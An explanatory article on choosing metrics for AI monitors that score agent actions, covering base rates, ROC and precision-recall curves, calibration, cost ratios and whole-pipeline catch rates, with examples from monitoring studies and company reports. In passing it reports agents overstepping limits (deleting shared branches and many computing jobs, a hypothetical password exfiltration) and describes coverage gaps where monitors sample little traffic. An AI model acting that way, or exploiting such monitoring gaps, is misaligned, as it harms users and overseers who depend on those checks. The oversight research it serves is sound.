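# How to score AI monitors that must catch rare dangerous actions

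## What a monitor's score means and why rare attacks make it hard to judge

An AI monitor reads what an AI agent does and gives each action a suspicion score, a number for how likely the action is to be dangerous. Developers use monitors to block actions before they run, or to select the few that people should review afterwards. To choose between two monitors, a developer runs both on a set of dangerous and harmless cases and computes a metric from the scores. Dangerous actions are rare in real use, and metrics differ a good deal in how they respond to that rarity, so the choice of metric can determine which monitor scores better.

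### What a monitor reads

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It runs a command, reads the result and picks its next step, often for hours. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", where branches are parallel versions of a software project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a search pattern to match them and issued a command to delete them. The user may have wanted to delete only the copies on their own machine. Claude Code's monitor, also a language model, checks such commands before they run, and its designers want it to block this one.

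From here on, an attack is any dangerous action the monitor should catch, so the branch deletion counts even though nobody intended harm. Every other action is a harmless case.

Most monitors read the transcript, the running record of the user's messages, the agent's commands and the results. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose from that record so that a persuasive excuse cannot sway the verdict. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likewise withholds the agent's private reasoning, and it defines a monitor as a language model plus the prompt that instructs it. A probe is a small classifier that instead reads activations, the internal numbers that the agent's model computes as it processes text. *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (Ferrao and Kumar, 2026) notes that a probe takes almost no extra compute because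 it reuses computation that the agent needs anyway, but it requires access to the agent's model.

Researchers also differ in what they count as one case. Storf and colleagues score whole runs. They gave some agents a secret harmful task, counted a run as an attack only if an automatic check confirmed that the task had succeeded, and dropped the roughly 49% of these runs without a confirmed success. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) scores single steps. A language model finds the first step that serves the secret task. That step and every later one count as attacks, and the earlier steps count as harmless. Both studies use test environments from the same family, SHADE-Arena, but their figures are not directly comparable.

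### The forms a suspicion score takes

The simplest output is a yes or a no, which leaves an operator nothing to adjust. Storf and colleagues instead ask for written reasoning followed by a whole number from 1 to 10, and found that this did much better than a yes-or-no answer when false alarms had to stay few. (If the model refuses or produces no valid number, they enter a 5.)

Whole numbers produce ties, and a language model holds finer information than it writes down. Before it emits a token, a word or piece of a word, it assigns every candidate a raw number called a logit. Ferrao and Kumar read two of these: z₀ for the token "0", meaning benign, and z₁ for the token "1", meaning harmful. Their score is

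s = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₀)).

A logit difference of zero gives a score of 0.5, a difference of 3 gives about 0.95, and a difference of −9.2 gives about 0.0001. Ferrao and Kumar tried this readout on an open model that they had not yet trained as a monitor, and it reached 0.698 on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect. The same model reached 0.486 when it gave a whole number from 0 to 10. Ties may explain part of the gap. Ferrao and Kumar suggest that the 0-to-10 score also does worse because it mixes how sure the model is with how bad the behaviour would be. An 8 might then stand for a near-certain nuisance or an unlikely catastrophe. This is a hypothesis, but it is a good reason not to treat an 8 as a probability of 0.8.

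Some developers ask the monitor directly for a probability. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) uses one language model to produce two numbers that look similar but measure different things. As a detector of rule-breaking, the model returns a suspicion score from 0 to 10, and as a forecaster, it returns a probability from 0 to 100.

Probe outputs are closer to probabilities in form. The probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained map activations to a number between 0 and 1, with 1 as the target for statements that the model believes to be false. To monitor an agent, they add a question after each tool call, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and fill in the reply once as "Yes." and once as "No." They then take the difference between the two probe scores, which can be negative and so is not a probability. They compare these probes with text monitors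 that give scores from 0 to 100, and with a baseline that subtracts the log-probability of a denial from that of an admission. Because these scales differ, readers can compare how the methods order the cases, but not what a score such as 0.3 means.

### Alarms, errors and Finley's tornadoes

To act on a score, an operator sets a threshold and raises an alarm whenever the score reaches it. For long runs, the operator also needs a rule for combining scores, as Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. Each case then has one of four outcomes. An alarm is a hit if the case is an attack and a false alarm if it is harmless. No alarm is a miss if the case is an attack and a correct negative if it is harmless.

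Weather forecasters met the trouble with counting these outcomes long before anyone built an AI monitor. In the spring of 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued forecasts, usually twice a day, of whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the results:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of a tornado (alarm) | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
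| Forecast of no tornado (no alarm) | 23 misses | 2,680 correct negatives | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

With attacks in place of tornadoes, the same table describes a monitor at one threshold. Five quantities follow from it.

- The base rate is the share of all cases that are attacks: 51 of 2,803, or 1.8%.
- The catch rate, or true positive rate (TPR), is the share of attacks that raise an alarm: 28 of 51, or 55%.
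- The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate (FPR), is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm: 72 of 2,752, or 2.6%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 28 of 100, or 28%.
- Accuracy is the share of all cases that come out right: 28 plus 2,680, out of 2,803, or 96.6%.

Finley reported the last of these. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have scored 98.2%. Withdrawing all 100 tornado forecasts turns 28 right answers into wrong ones and 72 wrong answers into right ones, a net gain of 44. Accuracy counts a missed tornado and a false alarm as equal errors, and when tornadoes are this rare, there are too few to outweigh even a modest number of false alarms.

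The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a different measure that November, equal to the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. Finley's forecasts score 0.523 on it, and a forecaster who never predicts a tornado scores zero. This fixes the absurd result, but the measure still depends on a judgement about how to trade off the two rates.

AI monitors have the same problem. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Code's full monitor blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's own employees, and let through 17% of 52 real dangerous actions. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, the monitor's accuracy would be about 99.6%, lower than the 99.9% of a monitor that never blocks anything. Its precision would be about 17%, meaning that about five in six of its alarms would be false. Storf and colleagues expect covert misbehaviour to be rare, and conclude that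 even a slightly imprecise monitor would swamp the people who check its alarms.

The names of these quantities are easy to confuse. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather and climate research body, lists a "false alarm ratio" of 72%, which is the share of tornado forecasts that turned out wrong, or the complement of precision. The false-alarm rate from the same table is 2.6%. Work on monitors also uses the miss rate, which is one minus the catch rate, as in *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors built on language models.

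Catch rate is measured only on attacks and false-alarm rate only on harmless cases, so adding more harmless cases of the same sort to a test set leaves both unchanged. Accuracy and precision, however, change with the proportion of attacks. This matters because test sets rarely resemble deployment. Storf and colleagues, for example, tested their monitors on 7,500 runs, half of which were attacks.

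A catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a monitor that blocks everything catches every attack. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one planted dangerous command among routine permission requests. The testers refused 13.6% of the planted commands, and the monitor blocked 89% of them. This large difference is strong evidence that people click through such prompts. But every planted command was dangerous, so the comparison alone doesn't show how often the testers or the monitor would have stopped harmless work.

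### The ROC curve

Each table of counts describes one threshold. Lowering the threshold can only add alarms, so neither the catch rate nor the false-alarm rate can fall. The receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve, plots the catch rate on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis for every possible threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where nothing raises an alarm, and ends at the top right, where everything does. If a monitor scores at random, its curve follows the diagonal on average. A better monitor's curve bends towards the top left corner, where every attack is caught with no false alarms.

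Claude Code's monitor illustrates the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks. It runs a quick filter that errs towards blocking, then a slower check of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone had a false-alarm rate of 8.5% and missed 6.6% of the 52 dangerous actions. Adding the slower check cut the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. On a plot of catch rate against false-alarm rate, these results are the points (8.5%, 93.4%) and (0.4%, 83%). Which is better depends on how harmful false alarms and missed attacks are.

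The form of the score limits which false-alarm rates an operator can choose. A scale from 1 to 10 offers only ten thresholds that raise any alarm, and the lowest flags everything. Suppose that 0.4% of harmless cases get a 10 and another 3% get a 9. An operator who can tolerate a false-alarm rate of 1% must either flag only the 10s, which gives a rate of 0.4%, or also flag a random subset of the 9s. A continuous score usually allows a finer choice of threshold.

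The ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores. If scores range from 0 to 1, squaring all of them turns a 0.4 into a 0.16 but leaves the curve unchanged.

### Calibration

Squaring the scores would damage their calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A monitor is calibrated if about 20% of the actions it scores 0.2 are attacks, and likewise for every other score. Calibration is a property of many cases together, so no single outcome can confirm or refute it.

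A monitor can be well calibrated without being useful. A forecaster who gave every district and period in Finley's data a 1.8% chance of a tornado would have been perfectly calibrated overall but would have warned nobody. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for false statements by language models, the detector with the best calibration after a correction to its scores ranked true and false statements barely better than chance. Another detector put 74% of its scores between 0.9 and 1.0 whether the statements were true or false, so an operator who took those scores at face value would have believed nearly every alarm.

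A monitor's score can come from the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens or from the confidence it states in words. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), either can be well calibrated while the other is not. A developer who checks the calibration of a monitor's token probabilities therefore learns little about the percentages the same model writes out.

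### Two ways to miss the same attack

Suppose two monitors, A and B, give scores meant as probabilities, and both read a transcript in which an agent copies a company's passwords to an outside server. Monitor A gives the action 0.4, and monitor B gives it 0.0001. The operator raises an alarm at 0.5, so neither monitor stops the copying, and the attack adds one miss to each monitor's table of counts.

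Monitor A gave the missed attack a probability of 0.4, while Monitor B gave it 0.0001. B's error is a confident miss, which means the monitor gave an attack a probability near zero. The operator could catch this attack with A by lowering the threshold to 0.3, but with B the threshold would have to drop to 0.0001. The number of false alarms at that threshold would depend on how many harmless actions B scores at least that high. There could be thousands, or hardly any if B scores almost all harmless actions even lower.

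The passwords are gone in either case. Should a metric treat the two misses alike?

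## Stating the decision before choosing a metric

Whether a metric should treat the two misses alike depends on what the operator will do with the scores. If the threshold will stay at 0.5, monitors A and B fail in the same way, and a metric can fairly count one miss for each. But if the operator may lower the threshold later, or if people read the fifty most suspicious runs each week, A's score could still lead someone to notice the theft, while B's probably could not. Before choosing a metric, an evaluator therefore needs to write down how the operator will use the scores.

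### Separate decisions and shared budgets

Claude Code's monitor checks each command separately, and blocking one deletion doesn't limit its ability to block the next. Anthropic also monitors its own employees' agents after they have acted, but there the decision is which runs researchers should read. They read about 50 a week, according to Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview. Each harmless run they read takes the place of another run, so an attack has to score higher than most of that week's other runs to be read.

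The evaluator also has to say whether the operator already knows the threshold. People often disagree about it. For example, doctors recommend the drug tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer when a patient's estimated risk is high enough, but older guidance set the threshold at 1.66% and the US Preventive Services Task Force now sets it at 3%. When cases compete for reviews, the evaluator instead has to say whether the operator knows the number of reviews, K.

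Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, who give the tamoxifen example, match metrics to the answers:

| | Operator decides each case separately | Cases compete for K reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or K uncertain | Brier score, log loss | AUROC, area under the precision-recall curve |
| Threshold or K known | Net benefit (accuracy if both errors cost the same) | Precision@K, recall@K |

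The Brier score and log loss are penalties on stated probabilities. Both equal the loss from the monitor's mistakes averaged over a range of thresholds, so they suit an operator who has not chosen a threshold. AUROC is the chance that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless case. The precision-recall curve plots precision against the catch rate. AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve depend only on the order of the scores, as does a review queue.

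Precision@K is the share of the K highest-scoring runs that are attacks, and recall@K is the share of all attacks that fall among those K. Suppose a week has 20 attacks and people can review 50 runs. If one monitor puts 12 attacks in its top 50 and another puts 9, their precision is 24% and 18%, and their recall is 60% and 45%. Both metrics always rank the monitors in the same order, because each divides the number of attacks caught by a number that is the same for both monitors. Recall is easier to interpret when attacks are rare. With only three attacks in the week, even a perfect monitor would have 6% precision, but its recall would be 100%.

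Flores and colleagues consider separate decisions with an uncertain threshold the most common situation in practice. They had a language model classify the metrics in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning, fairness and health. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers used accuracy, and fewer than 15% used a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score or log loss. The survey covers machine learning broadly and includes few if any AI monitors. Monitoring also involves review budgets more often than, say, medical treatment does.

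Many monitoring systems involve both kinds of decision. At Anthropic, a first monitor flags about 1% of the internal traffic it reads, a second stage discards 95% of those flags, and a summarising tool picks out what the researchers will read. The first monitor needs a threshold, while the summarising tool has to choose a fixed number of runs. An evaluator replacing only the first monitor should measure how many attacks it passes on for a given volume of flags. To judge the whole system, the evaluator should measure how many attacks are among the 50 runs the researchers read.

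### The cost of an average case

When the operator decides cases separately, the metric should follow from what mistakes cost. Let π be the base rate, M the cost of a missed attack and F the cost of a false alarm. A random case is an attack with probability π, and the monitor then misses it with probability 1 − TPR. It is harmless with probability 1 − π, and the monitor then raises an alarm with probability FPR. Adding the two gives

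expected cost per case = π × M × (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) × F × FPR.

The formula assigns no cost to a hit, although people spend time on real attacks too. Flores and colleagues handle this by assigning the same cost C to every alarm, right or wrong, and a larger cost L to every undetected attack. A miss then costs L − C more than a hit. If a review costs $20 and an undetected attack costs $2,020, then F is $20 and M is $2,000. The cost ratio M/F is 100, so missing an attack instead of catching it adds as much cost as 100 false alarms.

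Only this ratio matters for choosing between monitors, so an evaluator can measure everything in false alarms. Claude Code's monitor provides two options to compare: the quick filter alone (8.5% false alarms, 6.6% misses) and the filter plus the slower check (0.4% and 17%). Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. For every 1,000 actions, the filter alone would raise about 85 false alarms and miss 0.066 attacks on average, and the full monitor would raise 4 and miss 0.17. The costs, in units of one false alarm, are then:

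| Cost ratio | Filter alone | Filter plus slower check |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 151 | 174 |

The full monitor costs much less at a ratio of 100 and somewhat more at 1,000. The two options break even at a ratio of about 780, but that estimate is imprecise because the miss rates come from only 52 dangerous actions. If the difference in missed actions had been two larger or two smaller, the break-even ratio would have been about 570 or 1,230, respectively.

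Net benefit, the metric in the lower left cell of Flores and colleagues' table, equals π × TPR − (1 − π) × FPR ÷ (cost ratio). The expected cost equals M × (π − net benefit), so the monitor with the lowest expected cost always has the highest net benefit. Accuracy is guaranteed to rank monitors in the same order only when the cost ratio is 1.

The formula uses a single M for every attack. This assumption deserves more suspicion with AI agents than with medical tests, because a deleted branch and a stolen password file do very different amounts of harm. M can stand for the average harm if the monitor is about equally good at catching mild and severe attacks. Otherwise, the evaluator should compute the loss separately for each class of attack and add the results.

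### The best threshold for a calibrated score

The same two costs determine when to raise an alarm. Suppose that a calibrated monitor gives an action the score s, so that a share s of such actions are attacks. Staying silent costs s × M on average, and raising an alarm costs (1 − s) × F. The alarm is the cheaper choice when s × M is at least (1 − s) × F, which rearranges to

s ≥ F / (F + M) = 1 / (1 + cost ratio).

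With the $20 review and the $2,020 attack, the threshold is 20/2,020, or about 0.0099. An operator who raises alarms only at scores of 0.5 or higher acts as if a missed attack were no worse than a false alarm. At a threshold of 0.0099, monitor A's score of 0.4 for the password theft would have raised an alarm. Monitor B's score of 0.0001 would have raised one only if a missed attack were at least 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm.

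The base rate does not appear in this threshold because a calibrated score already reflects it. But the score has to be calibrated for deployment. A monitor calibrated on a test set in which half the runs are attacks will give scores that are far too high where attacks are rare. Flores and colleagues explicitly assume that the base rate stays the same. If the scores are not calibrated, the raw-score threshold that minimizes expected loss may be far from this one, and the evaluator has to find it from data.

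The formula also turns a vague disagreement about thresholds into a disagreement about how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. The two tamoxifen thresholds imply that one missed cancer is as bad as about 59 or about 32 needless treatments. An evaluator who can say only that a missed attack is as bad as 100 to 1,000 false alarms has still narrowed the threshold to between about 0.001 and 0.01. Flores and colleagues derive versions of the Brier score and log loss that average over such a range of thresholds.

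### Which part of the ROC curve matters

The cost formula also shows which points on a ROC curve are equally good. Raising the false-alarm rate by a small amount x adds (1 − π) × F × x to the expected cost, and raising the catch rate by y saves π × M × y. These cancel when

y / x = (1 − π) / (π × cost ratio).

This is the slope of the equal-cost lines. Every point on a line has the same expected cost, and lines nearer the top left corner have a lower expected cost. The best threshold is at the point where the monitor's curve touches the lowest-cost line it reaches.

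At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the slopes and thresholds are:

| Cost ratio | Slope of equal-cost lines | Best threshold for a calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 9.99 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

At a ratio of 100, one extra percentage point of false alarms is worth accepting only if the catch rate rises by about ten points. At a ratio of 1,000, a rise of one point is enough.

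The effect on the false-alarm rate can be large. An invented monitor whose catch rate is its false-alarm rate raised to the power 0.2 has a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. A line with a slope of 10 touches this curve at a false-alarm rate of about 0.75%, where the monitor catches 38% of attacks. With a slope of 1, the best point moves to a false-alarm rate of 13% and a catch rate of 67%. An evaluator who looked only at false-alarm rates below 1% would therefore miss the second operator's best point, even though attacks are equally rare for both operators.

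Peirce's measure for Finley's tornado forecasts, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, weights the two rates equally (a slope of 1). With 2,752 cases without a tornado and 51 with one, it counts one missed tornado as heavily as about 54 false alarms. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, anyone using the measure would be counting one missed attack as heavily as 999 false alarms, whether or not they had thought about that ratio.

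One practical objection to running a monitor at a false-alarm rate of 13% is that reviewers have limited time, and those who see mostly false alarms may stop reading alarms carefully. The formula doesn't account for this, because it gives the ten-thousandth false alarm the same weight as the first. Once the review queue is full, an extra false alarm can displace a real attack, and the decision then belongs in the right-hand column of Flores and colleagues' table. High false-alarm rates are easier to accept when a further automatic check, such as Claude Code's slower one, can handle the alarms at low cost.

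Operators who cannot say how much harm an attack would do often limit false alarms instead. Gao describes both approaches: maximise the catch rate while keeping false alarms under the limit, or state the benefits and harms and maximise the difference. Choosing a limit still implies a judgment about how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. If the ROC curve has a slope of 10 at the limit and one case in 1,000 is an attack, an operator who is content with that limit is acting as if a missed attack were as bad as about 100 false alarms. Gao's audit of activation monitors uses limits and does not measure how harmful missed attacks or false alarms are.

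### Steps, runs and tasks

The formulas so far count "cases", so an evaluator must define a case. A monitor may score every step of a run while people review whole runs, or one user's task may take several runs because the agent retries. Gao argues that a case should be the unit on which an alarm takes reviewers' time or interrupts work.

Suppose that each step of a harmless run raises a false alarm with probability p, independently of the others. One step stays silent with probability 1 − p, and all n steps stay silent with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one false alarm in the run is therefore

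1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 5% and ten steps, this is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40.1%.

Real steps are rarely independent. If an agent keeps using an unusual but harmless command, the monitor may flag it each time. In the extreme case every alarm falls in the same few runs, and the rate per run is only p. At the other extreme no two alarms ever share a run, and the rate is n × p, up to a maximum of 100%. Every form of dependence gives a rate between these bounds. For a rate of 5% per step, they are:

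| Steps in the run | Lowest possible rate per run | Rate if steps are independent | Highest possible rate per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.0% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 22.6% | 25% |
| 10 | 5% | 40.1% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 64.2% | 100% |

The range is so wide that the rate per step is a poor guide to the rate per run. Gao points out that adding steps to the test set would not help, because it would only make the estimate of the rate per step more precise. The evaluator has to count the harmless runs that contain an alarm. Claude Code's rate of 0.4% per action would give a 33% chance of at least one wrong block over 100 independent actions. Keeping the rate per run at 5% over ten independent steps would require a rate per step of about 0.5%.

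Reviewers' workload also depends on how they handle alarms. If they open each run once, however many alarms it contains, their workload depends on the alarm rate per run. If they handle each alarm separately, they face an average of n × p alarms per harmless run, whether or not the alarms are independent. In the ten-step example, that is half an alarm per harmless run.

Catch rates also depend on whether the monitor is scored on whole conversations or single responses, since it has several chances to catch an attack that takes several steps. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged 96% of conversations selected for stealth from the SHADE-Arena tests, but 72% of single synthetic responses. The conversations and responses also differed in content, so the unit scored explains only part of the gap. Anthropic notes that the monitor sometimes overlooked responses in which the agent considered a harmful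 action and then rejected it.

The base rate has to use the same unit as the error rates. If each run has 100 steps and one run in 1,000 contains a single attack step, then one step in 100,000 is an attack. At the same cost ratio, the equal-cost lines are about 100 times steeper for steps than for runs.

### Scoring the monitor or the whole pipeline

A person catches an attack only if the system monitors that part of the traffic, the monitor flags the attack, later filters keep the flag, and the reviewer recognises the attack. The catch rate of the whole pipeline is the product of the success rates at these four stages, each measured only on the attacks that reached that stage. Suppose a company monitors half its traffic, and the other three rates are 90%, 80% and 90%. The pipeline then catches about 32% of attacks. Improving the monitor to flag 95% would raise this only to about 34%, while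 monitoring all the traffic would double it.

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 review by the AI governance research centre GovAI, examined what companies publish about offline monitoring, which means checking an agent's actions after it has carried them out. Anthropic and OpenAI test their systems with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful acts that a misaligned agent might attempt. GovAI found that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the transcripts get through the full pipeline to human review. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI concluded that outsiders cannot judge the overall effectiveness of either system.

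GovAI asks companies to publish the share of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. Outsiders could use these figures to estimate the product above. GovAI also asks companies to report the delay between an attack and its detection, since detecting an attack a week late may prevent little harm. It asks that the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

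Anthropic's April 2026 report includes one small test of the later stages. Staff inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day of traffic, and the second stage forwarded four. With so few transcripts, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. Anthropic also says it regularly updates the second-stage filters without measuring how this affects the catch rate. The first monitor flagged two real incidents in which the model had accidentally deleted many computing jobs. A score for that monitor alone would count both as catches, but the pipeline did not bring them to the researchers, probably because the second stage focuses on more serious kinds of risk.

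One of Anthropic's monitors samples 25% of potentially consequential tool calls from common coding agents but only 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is. The chance of at least one check grows with the number of calls, as the chance of a false alarm does. If calls are sampled independently, a run with ten calls has a 94% chance of at least one check at the first rate and a 2% chance at the second. The commentary also describes an agent outside the monitored traffic that deleted a large number of jobs. Staff learned of it from the deletion itself. Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

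GovAI knew of no other companies that had published information about their offline monitoring, but Google DeepMind has also described a prototype. Shah and Flynn (2026), in *Securing the future of AI agents*, report that the prototype has analysed a million coding-agent tasks and that most flagged events came from misunderstanding or overeagerness. They name coverage, catch rate and time to response as the main measures but give no values. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all supplied non-public information about their agent monitoring for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an outside assessment of risks from AI agents inside companies. METR's public summary gives no catch rates.

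## Ranking metrics: AUROC, partial AUROC and the precision-recall area

A review queue depends only on the order of the scores, and ranking metrics measure that order. The most common is AUROC, the area under the ROC curve. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) estimated in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure ...* that more than 6,000 scientific papers a year were using it.

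### Counting pairs

To compute AUROC, an evaluator compares every attack with every harmless case and counts ties as half:

AUROC = (pairs where the attack scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (attacks × harmless cases).

Suppose a monitor gives three attacks the scores 0.90, 0.40 and 0.01, and three harmless cases 0.60, 0.20 and 0.02. The first attack scores higher than all three harmless cases, the second scores higher than two, and the third scores higher than none. The attack scores higher in 5 of the 9 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.56. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

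Lowering the third attack's score from 0.01 to 0.000001 leaves AUROC at 0.56, because the attack already scored below all three harmless cases. AUROC would change only if the attack's score fell below a harmless score it had been above. If the lowest harmless score had been 0.001 instead of 0.02, the same change would have lowered AUROC from 0.67 to 0.56.

In a larger test set, even that loss is close to zero. With 172 attacks and 1,203 harmless cases, there are 206,916 pairs, so an attack that drops below one more harmless case lowers AUROC by about 0.000005. Moving an attack from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers it by 1/172, or about 0.006, and a single miss can't lower it further, however confident the monitor was.

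The same holds if every score changes but their order stays the same. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the example of dividing every probability from a cancer model by 100. AUROC doesn't change, but a doctor who trusted the new numbers would advise even women at extreme risk against the more thorough operation. Similarly, if a monitor's scores were divided by 100, an alarm threshold of 0.0099 would flag only actions that originally scored 0.99 or more. According to Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, AUROC measures how an ideally calibrated version of the model would perform, not how the actual model performs.

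That can be an advantage when monitors score on different scales, as the probes and text monitors of Hollinsworth and colleagues do.

### Hand's objection

AUROC is the catch rate averaged over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, because the area under a curve of width 1 equals its average height. People often use it to summarise how good a monitor's decisions would be. One known weakness is that ROC curves can cross, in which case the monitor with the larger AUROC may be worse at every threshold an operator would consider.

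Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, raised a more basic objection. Write c for the cost of a miss as a share of the two costs together, M / (M + F). For any value of c, an operator can find the threshold with the lowest expected cost. An operator who is unsure about c can average these lowest costs, giving more weight to the more plausible values. Hand showed that one particular choice of weights leads to AUROC. If costs are scaled so that M + F = 1, then

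average lowest cost = 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC).

The weights that give this result come from the monitor's own scores. For a calibrated monitor the best threshold is 1 − c, so each threshold corresponds to one cost ratio. AUROC weights each of these cost ratios by the share of cases that get the corresponding score. (The formula is exact if the ROC curve has no dents, meaning that it never sags below a straight line between two of its points.)

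Suppose, as an invented example, that one case in 1,000 is an attack and that two monitors are both calibrated. The first gives 99% of cases a score of 0.0001 and the other 1% a score of 0.0901. These scores are the best thresholds when a missed attack is as bad as 9,999 false alarms and about 10 false alarms, respectively. The second monitor gives half of the cases 0.0002 and half 0.0018, which correspond to 4,999 and about 555 false alarms. Using AUROC therefore means evaluating the first monitor almost entirely as if a missed attack were as bad as 9,999 false alarms, and the second as if it were as bad as either 4,999 or 555. But how bad a missed attack is doesn't depend on which monitor missed it. Hand compares this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, and calling the one with the larger number taller.

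In this example, AUROC still ranks the better monitor higher. The first monitor scores 0.95 and the second 0.70, and the first has the higher ROC curve throughout, so its expected loss is lower at every cost ratio. The weights can change which monitor ranks higher only when the curves cross, which often happens when monitors are similar. Hand cites a comparison of several classifiers on ten datasets, only one of which had a classifier that was best throughout.

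Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every classifier. The default weights peak where the two errors cost the same, and cost ratios above 100 get only about 0.03% of the total weight, so the default is a poor fit for AI monitors. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) proposed a lopsided default for unbalanced problems. Hand's first recommendation was that researchers use their own beliefs about costs where they have any. An evaluator who thinks a missed attack is as bad as 100 to 1,000 false alarms could put all the weight on that range.

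### When the operator flags a share of cases

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the problem is the assumption that operators always find the best threshold. They instead imagined an operator who picks a case at random and uses its score as the threshold, with every value of c equally likely. The average cost is again a linear function of AUROC, but now the assumptions are the same for every monitor. However, this operator often picks a bad threshold, so even a perfect ranking has an average loss of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the two classes are weighted equally.

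The same researchers developed a more useful version of the argument. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, matched metrics to the ways in which operators set thresholds. They compared two models on one dataset. A naive Bayes model had an AUROC of 0.79 and a decision tree had 0.67. With all values of c equally likely, the expected losses were:

| How the operator sets the threshold | Naive Bayes | Decision tree | Matching metric |
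|---|---|---|---|
| Always at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 | Accuracy |
| At the probability that the costs imply | 0.328 | 0.231 | Brier score |
| So as to flag a share of cases that rises with c | 0.188 | 0.248 | AUROC |

The naive Bayes model ranked cases better, so it was the better choice for an operator who flags a fixed share of cases. An operator who reads the scores as probabilities would have done worse with it, because its probability estimates were worse.

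Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept part of this reply, agreeing that AUROC is coherent if outside limits determine what share of cases to flag, as when a bank can investigate only so many transactions. Monitoring with a review budget is the same kind of problem. They still object that AUROC treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. They doubt that anyone planning a screening programme considers examining almost everybody as likely as examining almost nobody.

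The complaint is hard to answer for AI monitors. If a monitor flags about 1% of traffic, as Anthropic's first monitor does, 99% of the range AUROC averages over lies above that rate. The flagging rule in the last row of the table has the same problem. Under the rule's simplest form, an operator for whom a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms would flag 99% of all cases.

### The precision-recall area

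The precision-recall curve replaces the false-alarm rate with precision, which depends on the base rate:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

Evaluators usually estimate the area under this curve with average precision. They go down the ranking, note the precision at each attack, and take the mean. In the six-score example, the attacks rank 1st, 3rd and 6th, so the precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and their mean is 0.72.

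Suppose the same monitor were scored on a test set with ten copies of each harmless case. AUROC would still be 0.56, but the precision at the three attacks would be 1/1, 2/12 and 3/33, and the mean would fall to 0.42 solely because attacks make up a smaller proportion of the cases.

The chance level of the precision-recall area also changes, because random scores get an area roughly equal to the base rate. In *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026) describe a common image test in which 90% of the cases count as anomalies, so random guessing would get about 0.90. In another of their datasets, 73% of the images contain a defect but only 3.3% of the pixels are defective, so the chance level depends heavily on whether images or pixels are scored. The same would apply to scoring an AI agent's whole runs or its individual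 steps.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated classifiers of fixed skill on sets of 10,000 cases in which 1%, 10% or 50% were positive. AUROC stayed the same on average, but the precision-recall area changed drastically. Subtracting the chance level from the area or dividing by it did not remove the effect of the share of positives, because the size of that effect depends on the shape of each classifier's curve.

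### Does rarity make AUROC misleading?

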